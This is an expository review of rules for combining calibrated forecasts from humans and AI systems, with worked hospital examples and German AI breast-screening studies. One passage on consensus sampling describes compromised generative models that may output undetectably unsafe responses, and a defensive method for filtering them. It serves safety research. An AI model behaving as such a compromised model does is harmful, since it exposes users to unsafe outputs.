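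For the cautious rule, an ε of 5% gives a hospital with 1,560 patients.

| Radiologist | Family doctor | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 260 | 247 |
| 70% | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| 5% | 35% | 520 | 26 |
| 20% | 55% | 100 | 95 |
| 20% | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| 5% | 55% | 80 | 4 |

Both doctors are calibrated. The radiologist, for example, gives 70% to 360 patients, of whom 252 are ill. She is wrong about 258 patients in all, and the family doctor is wrong about 384. The cautious rule again means treating nobody, which is wrong for all 402 patients who are ill.

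A rule that is reliable for agents who are never certain must therefore also be fixed deference. For such agents, the equivalence also holds as Peng and colleagues state it, because the two conditions fully determine the rule.

### How much the theorem rules out

No single hospital makes every rule fail. In any one hospital, a rule could predict, for each combination of forecasts, whichever outcome is more common among the patients with that combination, and it would be at least as accurate as the best doctor. But the right prediction for a given combination differs from one hospital to another, as the examples of the city and the county showed.

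The theorem also does not imply that bad settings are common. In the city hospital, the cautious rule was wrong about 40 of the 200 patients, the radiologist about 50 and the family doctor about 80. If the city hospital merged with the 87-patient hospital, the rule would still make fewer mistakes than either doctor, with 58 to the radiologist's 64 and the family doctor's 96. Merging it with three copies of the 87-patient hospital would put the rule just behind the radiologist. It would take 21 copies, with 1,827 patients, to make the rule less accurate than both doctors. Someone with good reason to think most patients resembled the city's could sensibly use the cautious rule, but that reason would have to come from something other than the doctors' calibration.

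The theorem also doesn't establish how large the losses are, and its proof isn't designed to find the largest. Applied to majority vote among three agents, with forecasts of 40%, 60% and 60% in each of the three possible orders, the construction produces 84 cases. Each agent is wrong about 16 of them and the majority about 18, a difference of less than three percentage points. The same rule did much worse, with nearly the same forecasts, in the twenty cases where the majority was right 40% of the time and its members were right 60% of the time.

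The theorem shows that calibration alone doesn't guarantee that a rule for combining forecasts will do at least as well as the least accurate forecaster, unless the rule is fixed deference or one of its variants for certain agents. Even if a hospital's doctors and computer model are all calibrated, a sensible formula for combining their forecasts could do worse than all of them. Peng and colleagues leave open which restrictions on the distribution of cases would allow other rules to succeed. They also note that the theorem doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers.

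### Two older impossibility theorems

The phrase "no free lunch" in the paper's title comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They studied search algorithms, which look for the best of a finite set of options by evaluating them one at a time. Let f be a function that assigns a value to every option, and let d be a particular sequence of values that an algorithm might find in its first m evaluations. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ that never evaluate the same option twice,

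Σ Pr(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ Pr(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible functions f. If every function counts equally, all algorithms therefore perform equally well on average. Suppose, for example, that there are two boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. Opening the left box first finds a prize immediately in two of the four possible arrangements, and so does opening the right box first. In larger problems, an algorithm that always moves towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values.

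Under both theorems, no method can come with a guarantee unless someone has specified the problem. Wolpert and Macready add that a problem's structure supports a guarantee only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. The two doctors' hospitals have plenty of structure, but a rule chosen without knowledge of that structure can't reliably exploit it.

The two theorems differ, though, in what they compare. Wolpert and Macready average performance over all problems and find that every algorithm ties. Peng and colleagues look for a single setting in which a rule does worse than its worst member. Rules are not all equal by this standard, because always deferring to the same agent never does worse than the worst member. Wolpert and Macready point out that their theorems don't directly address worst cases, where one algorithm may sometimes beat another by a wide margin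 without ever losing to it by a wide margin.

Calibration also makes some rules worse than others. A rule that always gave the opposite of the radiologist's answer would be right exactly when she was wrong. Since a calibrated agent is right at least half the time, this rule could not be more accurate than she is in any hospital. This differs from search algorithms, where worse performance on some problems is offset by better performance on others.

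Peng and colleagues also mention a resemblance to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow asked how to turn several people's rankings of some alternatives into one collective ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result, no procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions when there are more than two alternatives:

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
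- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

A dictatorship satisfies the first four conditions, just as fixed deference satisfies reliability. In both results the group respects unanimity, but Arrow has to assume this, whereas for combining rules it follows from reliability.

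But a combining rule chooses between only two classes, and with two alternatives majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. The inputs differ too. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of preference to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that letting people submit grades instead offers a way out of his theorem. Calibrated agents already report numbers on a common scale, where 70% means the same from every agent, yet the theorem of Peng and colleagues still holds. Peng and colleagues also judge a rule by its accuracy, which depends on outcomes. Arrow's conditions concern how a group should respect its members' preferences, and no outcome could prove the collective ranking wrong.

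Arrow's dictator and agent k have different powers. Other people's preferences may decide between two alternatives when Arrow's dictator is indifferent between them, but when agent k reports exactly one half, the other agents' forecasts may not affect the answer unless one of those agents is certain.

*Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) addresses a problem between Arrow's and this one. It starts from individual probabilities, as Peng and colleagues do, but asks for collective yes-or-no beliefs about many logically connected propositions. The group must settle each proposition using only the members' probabilities for that proposition, and must also believe whatever follows logically from its other beliefs. Under certain conditions, only oligarchies, in which a fixed subgroup determines what the group believes, meet these requirements. This result depends on the logical connections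 between propositions, whereas a rule for combining forecasts can fail on a single question.

*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) also concerns accuracy when the joint distribution is unknown. Two experts each recommend yes or no and forecast what the other will recommend. Pan and colleagues judge a rule by its worst-case regret, which is the most it can fall short of someone who knows the joint distribution. If the joint distribution can be anything, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always following the first expert, even with the extra forecasts. Other rules might do equally well, so this result doesn't make following one expert the only acceptable choice, whereas the theorem of Peng and colleagues does. The conclusion is still much the same, although regret compares a rule with the best possible use of the experts' information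 instead of with the worse of the two experts.

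## What changes if the rule may choose at random, give a probability or abstain

The theorem of Peng and colleagues covers rules that always name the same class for the same forecasts. It doesn't cover a hospital that tosses a coin for each patient to decide which doctor to follow, because two patients with identical forecasts may get different answers. It also doesn't cover a hospital that reports a probability instead of a class, or one that declines to answer when its doctors disagree.

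### Following an agent at random

Suppose the hospital follows each of n agents with probability 1/n, whatever they report. If their accuracies are A₁, …, Aₙ, its expected accuracy is (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/n, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Random choice therefore meets the worst-member standard, even if the agents aren't calibrated. But it can't achieve complementarity, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

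In the 32-patient hospital, averaging was right for 26 patients and each doctor was right for 28. The doctors agree on 24 patients and are right about all of them. For each of the other eight, exactly one doctor is right. Tossing a coin for each of those eight gives four right answers on average, for an expected total of 28. The actual total can range from 24 to 32 and is below 28 about 36% of the time, so the guarantee holds only for expected accuracy.

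The coin's odds also must not depend on the forecasts. Suppose the hospital uses a coin that picks the more confident doctor 60% of the time when the two disagree. The more confident doctor is wrong about six of the eight disputed patients, so the expected total falls to 27.6, below either doctor's total. In this hospital, any bias towards the more confident doctor, however small, would push it below both.

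Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, ask when random choice is the best anyone can do. Their agents are equally well informed, and each recommends yes or no. The decision maker knows the base rate and how reliable a single agent is, but not how the agents' errors are correlated. A rule sets the probability of answering yes based on the share of agents who recommend yes. The "random dictator" rule follows one agent drawn at random, so its probability of answering yes equals that share.

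Let μ be the base rate, a the probability that an agent recommends yes when the truth is no, and b the probability that it recommends yes when the truth is yes. Each agent then has accuracy (1 − μ)(1 − a) + μb, and so does the random dictator. No rule can guarantee more, because the agents might all make the same recommendation every time. Arieli and colleagues show that the random dictator is the only rule that guarantees this much. The share of agents recommending yes can vary from case to case in any way, provided it averages b when the truth is yes and a when the truth is no. The random dictator's accuracy depends only on those two averages. Any other rule is less accurate than a single agent under some pattern of correlation.

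They obtain a similar result for worst-case regret, measured against someone who knows the correlations. If 1/n ≤ a < b ≤ (n − 1)/n, the random dictator is the only rule that minimizes worst-case regret, which then equals a single agent's error rate. When the correct answer is yes in half the cases, three agents who are each 60% accurate on both kinds of case meet this condition (a = 0.4 and b = 0.6). In the twenty cases where such agents had a misleading majority, majority vote fell 60 percentage points short of the best possible rule, and the random dictator would fall 40 short on average. Groups of more accurate agents must be larger to meet the condition, with ten agents needed at 90% accuracy.

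Majority vote can do far worse than a random dictator. If 101 agents are each right 51% of the time, the worst-case formula for majorities implies that their majority could be right less than 3% of the time. In that case, someone who knew the correlations would always be right, and the random dictator would still be right 51% of the time.

With only two agents, the random dictator may not have the lowest regret. Suppose half the patients are ill, and each of two doctors recommends treating 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, which makes each doctor 85% accurate. The doctors disagree about 40% of the ill if they never miss the same patient, but they can disagree about at most 20% of the healthy. Under the formulas of Arieli and colleagues, the rule therefore recommends treatment with probability two thirds when the doctors disagree. This lowers the worst-case regret to 6.7 percentage points,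 from 10 for the random dictator. But if the doctors disagree about 20% of the healthy and none of the ill, the rule is only 83.3% accurate, which is worse than both doctors. Here, minimising regret and never doing worse than the worst member require different rules.

When the decision maker doesn't know how accurate the two experts are, as in the setting of Pan and colleagues, choosing at random can't bring the worst-case regret below 50 percentage points, which always following the first expert already achieves.

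Random choice also assumes that the agents are honest. If k of the n agents lie, a rule that picks an agent at random will follow a liar with probability k/n. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that if the share of liars is small enough, the rule with the lowest worst-case regret discards the k highest and k lowest reports and then follows one of the remaining agents at random.

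### Giving a probability

A forecast q has squared error (q − Y)², where Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write p̄ for the average of the forecasts p₁, …, pₙ. Splitting each pᵢ − Y into (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − Y) and expanding the squares gives

(p̄ − Y)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Y)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

because the cross terms add up to zero. The last term measures how much the agents disagree, and it is never negative. In every single case, then, the average forecast has a squared error no greater than the members' average squared error. The same holds over any collection of cases, so by this measure averaging can't do worse than the worst member. The argument uses only the convexity of the square and doesn't require calibration. Peng and colleagues mention this guarantee in their conclusion, and leave open whether complementarity can be achieved under measures other than accuracy.

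In the 32-patient hospital, each of the two doctors has a mean squared error of 0.098, and the average of their forecasts has a lower error of 0.068. But the average gives the right class for only 26 patients, while each doctor is right for 28.

The difference comes from the eight disputed patients. Six of them are healthy, and for each of these one doctor gives 80% and the other 25%. The average, 52.5%, has a squared error of 0.28, which is lower than the doctors' mean squared error of 0.35 for these patients. But it classifies all six as ill, so averaging makes six mistakes where each doctor makes three. Each doctor also makes one mistake about the two disputed patients who are ill, and averaging makes none. Overall, averaging makes two more mistakes than either doctor.

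Squared error also summarizes performance across every threshold. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose forecast probability of illness exceeds t, and counts a penalty of t for each healthy patient treated and 1 − t for each ill patient missed. Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, the penalty is exactly half the squared error. A lower squared error therefore means a lower average penalty, but the penalty at a threshold of one half may still be higher. With a threshold of 60%, the average forecast would be right about all 32 patients, while each doctor would still make four mistakes. Nobody could know this from the forecasts alone, and in another hospital averaging might fail at 60%.

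A low squared error limits the number of mistakes. A forecast on the wrong side of one half has a squared error of at least a quarter, so the error rate is at most four times the mean squared error. For the average forecast in the 32-patient hospital, that limit is 27%, and the actual error rate is 18.75%.

### When averaging beats a random expert

The identity guarantees that averaging is at least as good as a random expert, but the gain depends on how much the experts disagree, and there is no gain if they all report the same thing. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for conditions that guarantee a rule captures a good share of the experts' combined knowledge. They start from informational substitutes, meaning that each further expert's evidence is worth less the more evidence one already has. They measure the worth of evidence by how much it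 reduces squared error compared with reporting the base rate.

If k experts' evidence has diminishing returns in this sense, their separate gains add up to at least the gain from all the evidence together. An expert chosen at random therefore achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the possible improvement. The 32-patient hospital doesn't meet the condition, because the second doctor's evidence is worth more once the first doctor's is known. The base-rate forecaster's squared error there is 0.152. Each doctor alone reduces that error by 0.054, but the two together identify every ill patient and reduce it by the full 0.152.

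With k experts, diminishing returns alone don't allow a guarantee better than 1/k. Neyman and Roughgarden prove this with secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces so that any r pieces reveal it and fewer than r reveal nothing. The secret is the answer to the question, each expert gets one piece, and r is chosen at random from 1 to k and announced. Any m experts who pooled their pieces would learn the secret with probability m/k, so each additional expert adds the same amount and returns never increase. But if r is 2 or more, no expert alone learns anything about the answer, so they all report the base rate, and combining their forecasts doesn't help. The forecasts are informative only when r is 1, which has probability 1/k.

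*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, shows that under a stronger condition, called projective substitutes, averaging guarantees a substantial improvement over trusting a random expert. If the base rate is also known, a rule can guarantee even more by "extremizing", or moving the average away from the base rate by a constant factor.

A third hospital, with the same radiologist and family doctor as in the city and the county, shows the reason for extremizing. Each pair of forecasts again covers 50 patients, and 45% of all patients are ill.

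| Radiologist | Family doctor | Average | Share actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 62.5% | 80% |
| 70% | 35% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 20% | 55% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 35% | 27.5% | 10% |

Both doctors are calibrated, but every average of their forecasts lies exactly halfway between the 45% base rate and the true probability. Doubling the average's distance from 45% therefore gives the right probability in every row and lowers the squared error from 0.193 to 0.175, below the radiologist's 0.185. In the city hospital, the same doubling would give 60% to a group of patients of whom only 40% are ill. The right factor may differ between hospitals, so the guarantee needs a condition on how the experts' evidence is related.

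### Why averaging never beats the better forecast on a single case

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves an impossibility result that seems at first to contradict these gains. If a rule's output always lies between the agents' lowest and highest probabilities, as an average does, its error on any single case cannot be smaller than that of the most accurate agent on that case. The best forecast is the highest one if the answer is yes and the lowest one if it is no, and the rule never goes beyond either. The proof works for any measure of error that never rewards moving a probability away from the truth, including squared error.

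The benchmark is much harder to match than the most accurate member. It is the error of someone who always uses whichever doctor's forecast will turn out closer for each patient, which in the 32-patient hospital is a squared error of 0.012. The average's error of 0.068 is far worse than this but better than either doctor's 0.098, so by squared error averaging achieves complementarity in the usual sense. The two doctors err on different patients, and averaging reduces the large errors of both but never improves on the better forecast for any one patient.

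Ferrario argues that the stricter benchmark suits medicine and other work where individual errors matter. It is a useful measure of how much better a combination could have been, but it isn't an option for a hospital choosing between its radiologist and an average, because the hospital doesn't always know which doctor to believe. To beat the benchmark, a rule has to go outside the range of the forecasts, as extremizing does when it turns 70% and 55% into 80%. Ferrario suggests averaging the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and multiplying the result by a factor above 1. With a factor of 2, two forecasts of 80% become 94%, which reduces the error if the patient is ill and increases it if not.

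### Declining to answer

A rule that may abstain can be set to answer only when all the agents name the same class. It is then wrong only in cases that every agent gets wrong, so it can't make more mistakes in total than the most accurate agent. In both the city and the county hospital, the radiologist and the family doctor agree on 100 of the 200 patients and are right on 85 of those. The rule makes 15 mistakes and the radiologist makes 50, but somebody still has to decide on the other 100 patients.

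With two agents, the answers the rule gives are also at least as accurate as the agents are on average. Let y be the share of cases where both agents are right, x the share where both are wrong, and A their average accuracy. Then y − x = 2A − 1. Among the cases the rule answers, the share it gets right minus the share it gets wrong is (y − x)/(x + y). This is at least 2A − 1 when A is one half or more, as it is for calibrated agents.

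This second guarantee fails for three agents. In the arrangement that was best for majority vote, two of the three agents were right in each of nine cases and all three were wrong in the tenth. A rule that requires unanimity answers only the tenth case and gets it wrong. It makes one mistake in ten cases, fewer than any member, but its accuracy on the cases it answers is zero.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) developed a method called consensus sampling, which uses abstention to combine generative models, the programs that write text or produce images in response to a prompt. A generative model assigns a probability to each possible response and draws one at random. Some responses may be unsafe in ways that nobody can detect by looking at them, and some of the models may be compromised without anyone knowing which. The user has k models, and chooses a number s of models to require some agreement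 from and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Work out the probability that each of the k models gives to that response. Divide the average of the s smallest of these probabilities by the average of all k.
3. Output the response with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise discard it and start another round, or abstain if this was round R.

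Step 1 draws a response with probability equal to its average probability over all k models. Multiplying this by the ratio gives the chance that a given round outputs the response, which is the average of its s smallest probabilities. That average can't exceed the response's average probability under any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe responses shows that the chance of an unsafe output in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average risk.

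Suppose one honest model gives harmless response A 60% of the time and harmless response B 40% of the time, and a second honest model does the reverse. A third, compromised model always gives the unsafe response C. Picking a model at random would produce C a third of the time. With s = 2, the rule never outputs C, because two of the three models give it a probability of zero. In each round, the rule has a 20% chance of outputting A and a 20% chance of outputting B, so it abstains after five rounds about 8% of the time.

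The choice of s trades safety against usefulness. With s = 3 the method accepts every draw, so it is the same as random choice. With s = 1 any model can veto a response by giving it a probability of zero, and in the example the compromised model would veto everything the honest models wrote. More rounds reduce abstentions but weaken the bound. The method depends on the safe models often giving substantial probability to the same responses, which may be rare for long texts because they can be worded in many ways. It offers no protection if fewer than s of the models are safe, and even a small risk per prompt adds up over many prompts. Like the unanimity rule, it limits how often it gives a bad response, counted over all prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the responses it gives are safer than average.

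### More than two classes

Random choice and averaging keep their guarantees when a question has three or more possible answers. A rule that follows a randomly chosen member still has the members' average accuracy, and the convexity argument for averaging applies to each answer's probability separately. Peng and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to such questions.

The theorem for two classes also constrains a rule that chooses among three. Suppose a rule must choose between pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure, and must also work in hospitals where only two of these ever occur and the doctors know it. In those hospitals, the theorem forces the rule to follow one doctor, and it must be the same doctor for every pair of diagnoses. Suppose instead that the rule followed the radiologist on pneumonia or bronchitis and the family doctor on pneumonia or heart failure. A hospital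 could have two equal groups of patients, one for each pair. The radiologist could be right 60% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, and the family doctor 80% in the first and 60% in the second. Each doctor would then be right 70% of the time overall, but the rule would be right only 60% of the time.

This doesn't settle what a rule may do when all three diagnoses are possible. The proof for two classes relies on an agent being right about at least half of the cases it can't tell apart, but a doctor who reports 40%, 30% and 30% is right about only 40% of such cases.

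For rules that choose at random, *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* extends its main result to any finite number of possible truths, provided the decision maker has only two actions. An earlier version of the paper lists the case of more than two actions as an open problem. Guo and Kong treat several possible answers when some agents may lie. Their rule discards k reports of each answer and then follows one of the remaining agents at random.

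## Letting one agent overrule another's obvious errors

Because the theorem makes an exception for certainty, a rule can answer for every patient without randomizing and still be more accurate than every agent. Peng and colleagues suggest making either the human or the algorithm mainly responsible for decisions and having the other correct only obvious mistakes. In its strict form, this override rule follows a default agent unless a second agent reports exactly 0% or 100%, when it follows the second agent instead.

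If both agents are calibrated, the override rule is never less accurate than the default agent. When a calibrated agent gives 100% to a group of cases, the outcome is yes in all of them, whatever the other agent forecasts. Overruling the default agent in these cases therefore never introduces an error and may correct one. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same two requirements, avoiding harm and allowing complementarity, to design a method for a human and an AI to draw up a set of likely answers together.

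In the 32-patient hospital, each agent is right about 28 patients, and averaging their forecasts gives the right answer for 26. Agent 2 is certain about 13 patients, all of whom are ill. Agent 1 disagrees about only one of them, giving that patient a 25% chance of being ill. With agent 1 as the default, overruling it on that patient raises the number of correct answers from 28 to 29.

The gain can be larger, and it depends on which agent is the default. In the 87-patient hospital where the cautious rule failed, the radiologist makes 14 mistakes and the family doctor makes 16. If the radiologist is the default and the family doctor may overrule her when he is certain, the hospital makes 11 mistakes. If he is the default and she may overrule him when she is certain, it makes 7. The less accurate doctor is the better default here because she is certain about nine of the patients he gets wrong,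 while he is certain about three of those she gets wrong.

Now suppose the 32-patient hospital lets agent 2 overrule agent 1 whenever agent 2 reports 80% or more. Agent 2 then also overrules agent 1 on the three healthy patients for whom agent 1 reports 25% and agent 2 reports 80%. Agent 1 was right about all three, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from 29 to 26, which is lower than either agent's own total.

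Of the 15 patients for whom agent 2 predicts 80%, it is wrong about only these three. In general, if an agent is wrong about a share e of a group of cases, it can be wrong about up to e/s of any part that makes up a share s of the group, or about the whole part if s is no larger than e. Here e and s are both 20%, so agent 2 can be wrong about all three patients. The limit is zero for every part only if e is zero, which is why the theorem makes an exception only for certainty.

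### What near-certainty is worth

Although near-certainty can't make a rule reliable, it does limit the damage. Suppose the second agent is at least 1 − e sure of its answer in a share q of all cases, and may overrule the default agent in those cases. Let d be the share of them in which the two agents disagree. Overruling then changes the answer in a share dq of all cases. There are only two classes, so exactly one agent is right in each disagreement. If w is the share of all cases in which the second agent overrules wrongly,

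change in accuracy = (dq − w) − w = dq − 2w.

Because the second agent is calibrated, it is both nearly certain and wrong in at most a share eq of all cases, so w is at most eq. Also, w is at most dq, because the second agent can overrule only when it disagrees. The change is therefore at least −w, and so at least −eq, which means that overruling lowers accuracy by at most eq. Since w is at most eq, the change is also at least q(d − 2e), so overruling is sure to help if the agents disagree in more than a share 2e of the cases in which the second agent is nearly certain.

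Suppose a second doctor is 95% sure about 400 of 1,000 patients, so e is 5% and q is 40%. This doctor is wrong about 20 of the 400. In the worst case, the default doctor disagrees only about those 20, and overruling turns 20 right answers into wrong ones, a loss of two percentage points. If the doctors disagree about 40 patients, or 10% of the 400, the second doctor is right about at least 20 of them, and overruling does no net harm. If they disagree about 100, the second doctor is right about at least 80, and the hospital gains at least 60 right answers, or six percentage points.

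The hospital can run this disagreement test without knowing any patient's true diagnosis, because it only needs to count how often the doctors name different classes. It can also make the test sharper by replacing e with a calibrated agent's average doubt, meaning one minus its confidence, which equals the agent's error rate. If the second doctor is calibrated and is 95% sure about half of the 400 patients and 99% sure about the other half, the average doubt is 3%, and disagreement about more than 6% of the patients is enough.

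The test gives no such assurance when the 32-patient hospital lets agent 2 overrule whenever agent 2 is at least 80% sure. Agent 2 is that sure about 28 patients, with an average doubt of 3/28, or 11%. Passing the test would require the doctors to disagree about more than 21% of these 28 patients, but they disagree about only four, or 14%.

Too much disagreement between two agents is a warning sign. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. Suppose the default doctor's forecasts imply an accuracy of 95%, which allows him 50 errors, and the second doctor should be wrong about at most 20 of the 400 patients. The two can then disagree about at most 70 of those 400. If they disagree about 100, as in the last example, and the second doctor does make at most 20 errors, the default doctor's forecasts can't be calibrated. The guaranteed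 gain of six points assumes that they are, so it no longer holds.

The theorem distinguishes sharply between certainty and 99.9% confidence, but the possible loss of accuracy shrinks smoothly as doubt shrinks. A rule that lets an agent overrule the default agent at 99.9% confidence is unreliable, but its accuracy can never fall more than 0.1 percentage points below the default agent's. Whether that loss is negligible depends on how accurate the default agent already is. In the earlier example of a hospital with 362 patients, letting one doctor overrule the other at 95% confidence lowers accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, but it raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 18.

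If several agents may overrule the default, their possible losses add up. With ten agents who are each 95% sure in 40% of cases, the limit on the total loss rises from two points to 20. The rule must also specify which agent prevails when two disagree, because calibrated agents who are 95% sure can contradict each other, although calibrated agents who are certain can't.

### Right in more than half of the disagreements

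The formula dq − 2w implies that overruling raises accuracy if and only if the second agent is right in more than half of the disagreements in which it overrules. This holds whether or not the agents are calibrated, and whatever the second agent's overall accuracy.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a less accurate agent overrules a more accurate one. They compared an AI program with the original decisions of single radiologists on past scans from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. They reweighted the test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans to match a real screening population. The radiologists correctly identified 87.2% of the cancers and 93.4% of the normal scans, compared with 84.6% and 91.3% for the AI.

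Leibig and colleagues then simulated a rule under which the AI's most confident verdicts, whether cancer or normal, were binding and the radiologist decided the rest. The rule correctly identified 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers and 1.0 point more of the normal scans than the radiologists did alone, so the AI must have been right in more than half of the disagreements it decided. The rule didn't rely only on the AI's confidence, because they had chosen the confidence thresholds using other scans with known outcomes. The data included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so the results couldn't count any that the AI detected but both original radiologists had missed. The AI's maker, Vara, paid for the study.

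The requirement that the second agent be right in more than half of its changes applies when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that missing an illness is c times as bad as a false alarm. Changing a no to a yes then gains c if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, so it helps on average when the second agent is right in more than 1/(1 + c) of such changes. For c = 9, this threshold is 10%. Changing a yes to a no helps only if the second agent is right in more than c/(1 + c) of such changes, which is 90% for c = 9.

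### Whether anyone can know that an agent is certain

An agent may report 100% without being entitled to, and a record of past successes can't fully establish that it is. Suppose an agent has claimed certainty in n cases and been right every time. If its true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time solves

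(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. With 95% confidence, then, 300 cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%. No finite record brings the limit to zero. In practice the hospital has a nearly certain agent with e = 3/n, and has to accept the small possible loss that goes with it. After 3,000 cases without an error, letting the agent overrule in 40% of all cases would cost at most about four right answers per 10,000 patients.

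This record of 300 successes may not show how reliable the second agent is when the default agent disagrees with it. The second agent could still have an error rate of 1%, and if the two disagree in only 1% of such cases, the second agent could be wrong in every disagreement.

A record of the disagreements is far more useful. If the second agent were right in at most half of them, its chance of being right five times in a row would be at most 1 in 32. If it is right in all of the first five independent disagreements, the hospital can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that letting it overrule the first agent helps on average. This requires knowing the true diagnosis for only five patients, though five disagreements may take a long time to occur. The hospital would then be using outcomes, rather than certainty, to learn where to defer.

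Both kinds of record are reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from five services of Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect decisions. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the program's threshold needed recalibrating. A record also stops applying when the agent changes, because a new version of a program has no record of its own.

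### The safety net in German breast screening

The German breast screening programme has tried something close to an override rule on a large scale. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use viewing software with an AI program from Vara. If a radiologist using it read the scan as normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the reading or reject the alert.

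For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists used this software. The AI rated 3,959 of their scans as highly suspicious. In 2,233 of these cases, a radiologist had read the scan as normal and then saw the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had breast cancer.

In this arrangement, the radiologist takes a second look and decides, so the AI doesn't overrule anyone. The AI's alerts are also far from certain. Screening found 1,679 cancers in this group, 20 of them in scans that the AI had tagged as normal. Even if the AI had rated all the other 1,659 as highly suspicious, they would make up only 42% of the scans with that rating. Unless many more cancers were missed among the rejected alerts, a calibrated agent that gave all these scans the same probability of cancer would put it below one half, and so would answer no.

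Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have been missed. An alert appeared when one radiologist had read the scan as normal, and the other may already have called it suspicious.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that suggest how much difference this makes. At another German screening unit, two radiologists and a different AI program, Transpara, each assessed the scans of 15,356 women. Any scan that one of the three flagged went to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had read it as normal. Screening found 115 cancers. On average, one radiologist flagged 88 of them, and one radiologist together with the AI flagged 111, a gain of 23. But the two radiologists together flagged 105, so adding the AI to both gained only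 10, because the second radiologist had already caught more than half of the cancers that the AI would have added to a single reader's.

| | Eisemann and colleagues | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened with the AI | 260,739 | 15,356 |
| Scans the AI flagged | 3,959 | 1,223 |
| Flagged scans read as normal | 2,233, by a radiologist using the AI | 861, by both radiologists |
| Recalls that followed | 541 | 149 |
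| Cancers found | 204 | 10 |

Vara's program flagged 1.5% of scans and Transpara flagged 8%. Of the recalls that followed an accepted Vara alert, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 7% of the extra recalls at the unit using Transpara. Vara's stricter threshold probably explains part of this difference, but the comparison is rough because the programs and the kinds of disagreement also differ. In both studies, most of the recalled women didn't have cancer, so the recalls lowered overall accuracy. Assuming that screening would otherwise have missed all these cancers, the recalls were worthwhile in the Vara study if missing a cancer is at least 1.7 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, and in the Transpara study if it is at least 14 times as bad.

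Most people would accept both ratios, but more alerts don't always lead to more cancers being found. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* notes that an older generation of computer-aided detection programs increased recalls and biopsies without improving cancer detection.

Nobody can yet calculate how often the AI was right in the German disagreements. It was right in at least 204 of the 2,233 alerts, or 9%, but the true number could be higher. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the study doesn't report how many of these were followed by a recall or a cancer diagnosis. Some of those women may still have been recalled because the other radiologist found the scan suspicious. Another 536 alerts were accepted but didn't lead to a recall, so nobody tested those women further at the time. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of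 follow-up to find out whether radiologists had missed cancers when they rejected alerts. Some rejections are certainly correct. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* examines Norwegian scans that an AI had placed in the top 5% for risk and both radiologists had read as normal, from women who remained free of cancer through two more screening rounds. But the researchers selected the scans for that outcome, so the sample can't show how common such false alarms are.

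Comparing the women screened with and without the AI raises a different problem, because the radiologists chose when to use it. Some read the scans tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during data collection and changed their analysis to give most weight to the kinds of scan that the same radiologists read both with and without the AI. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 6.0 without. Afterwards they were 6.7 and 5.7, making the rate with the AI 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

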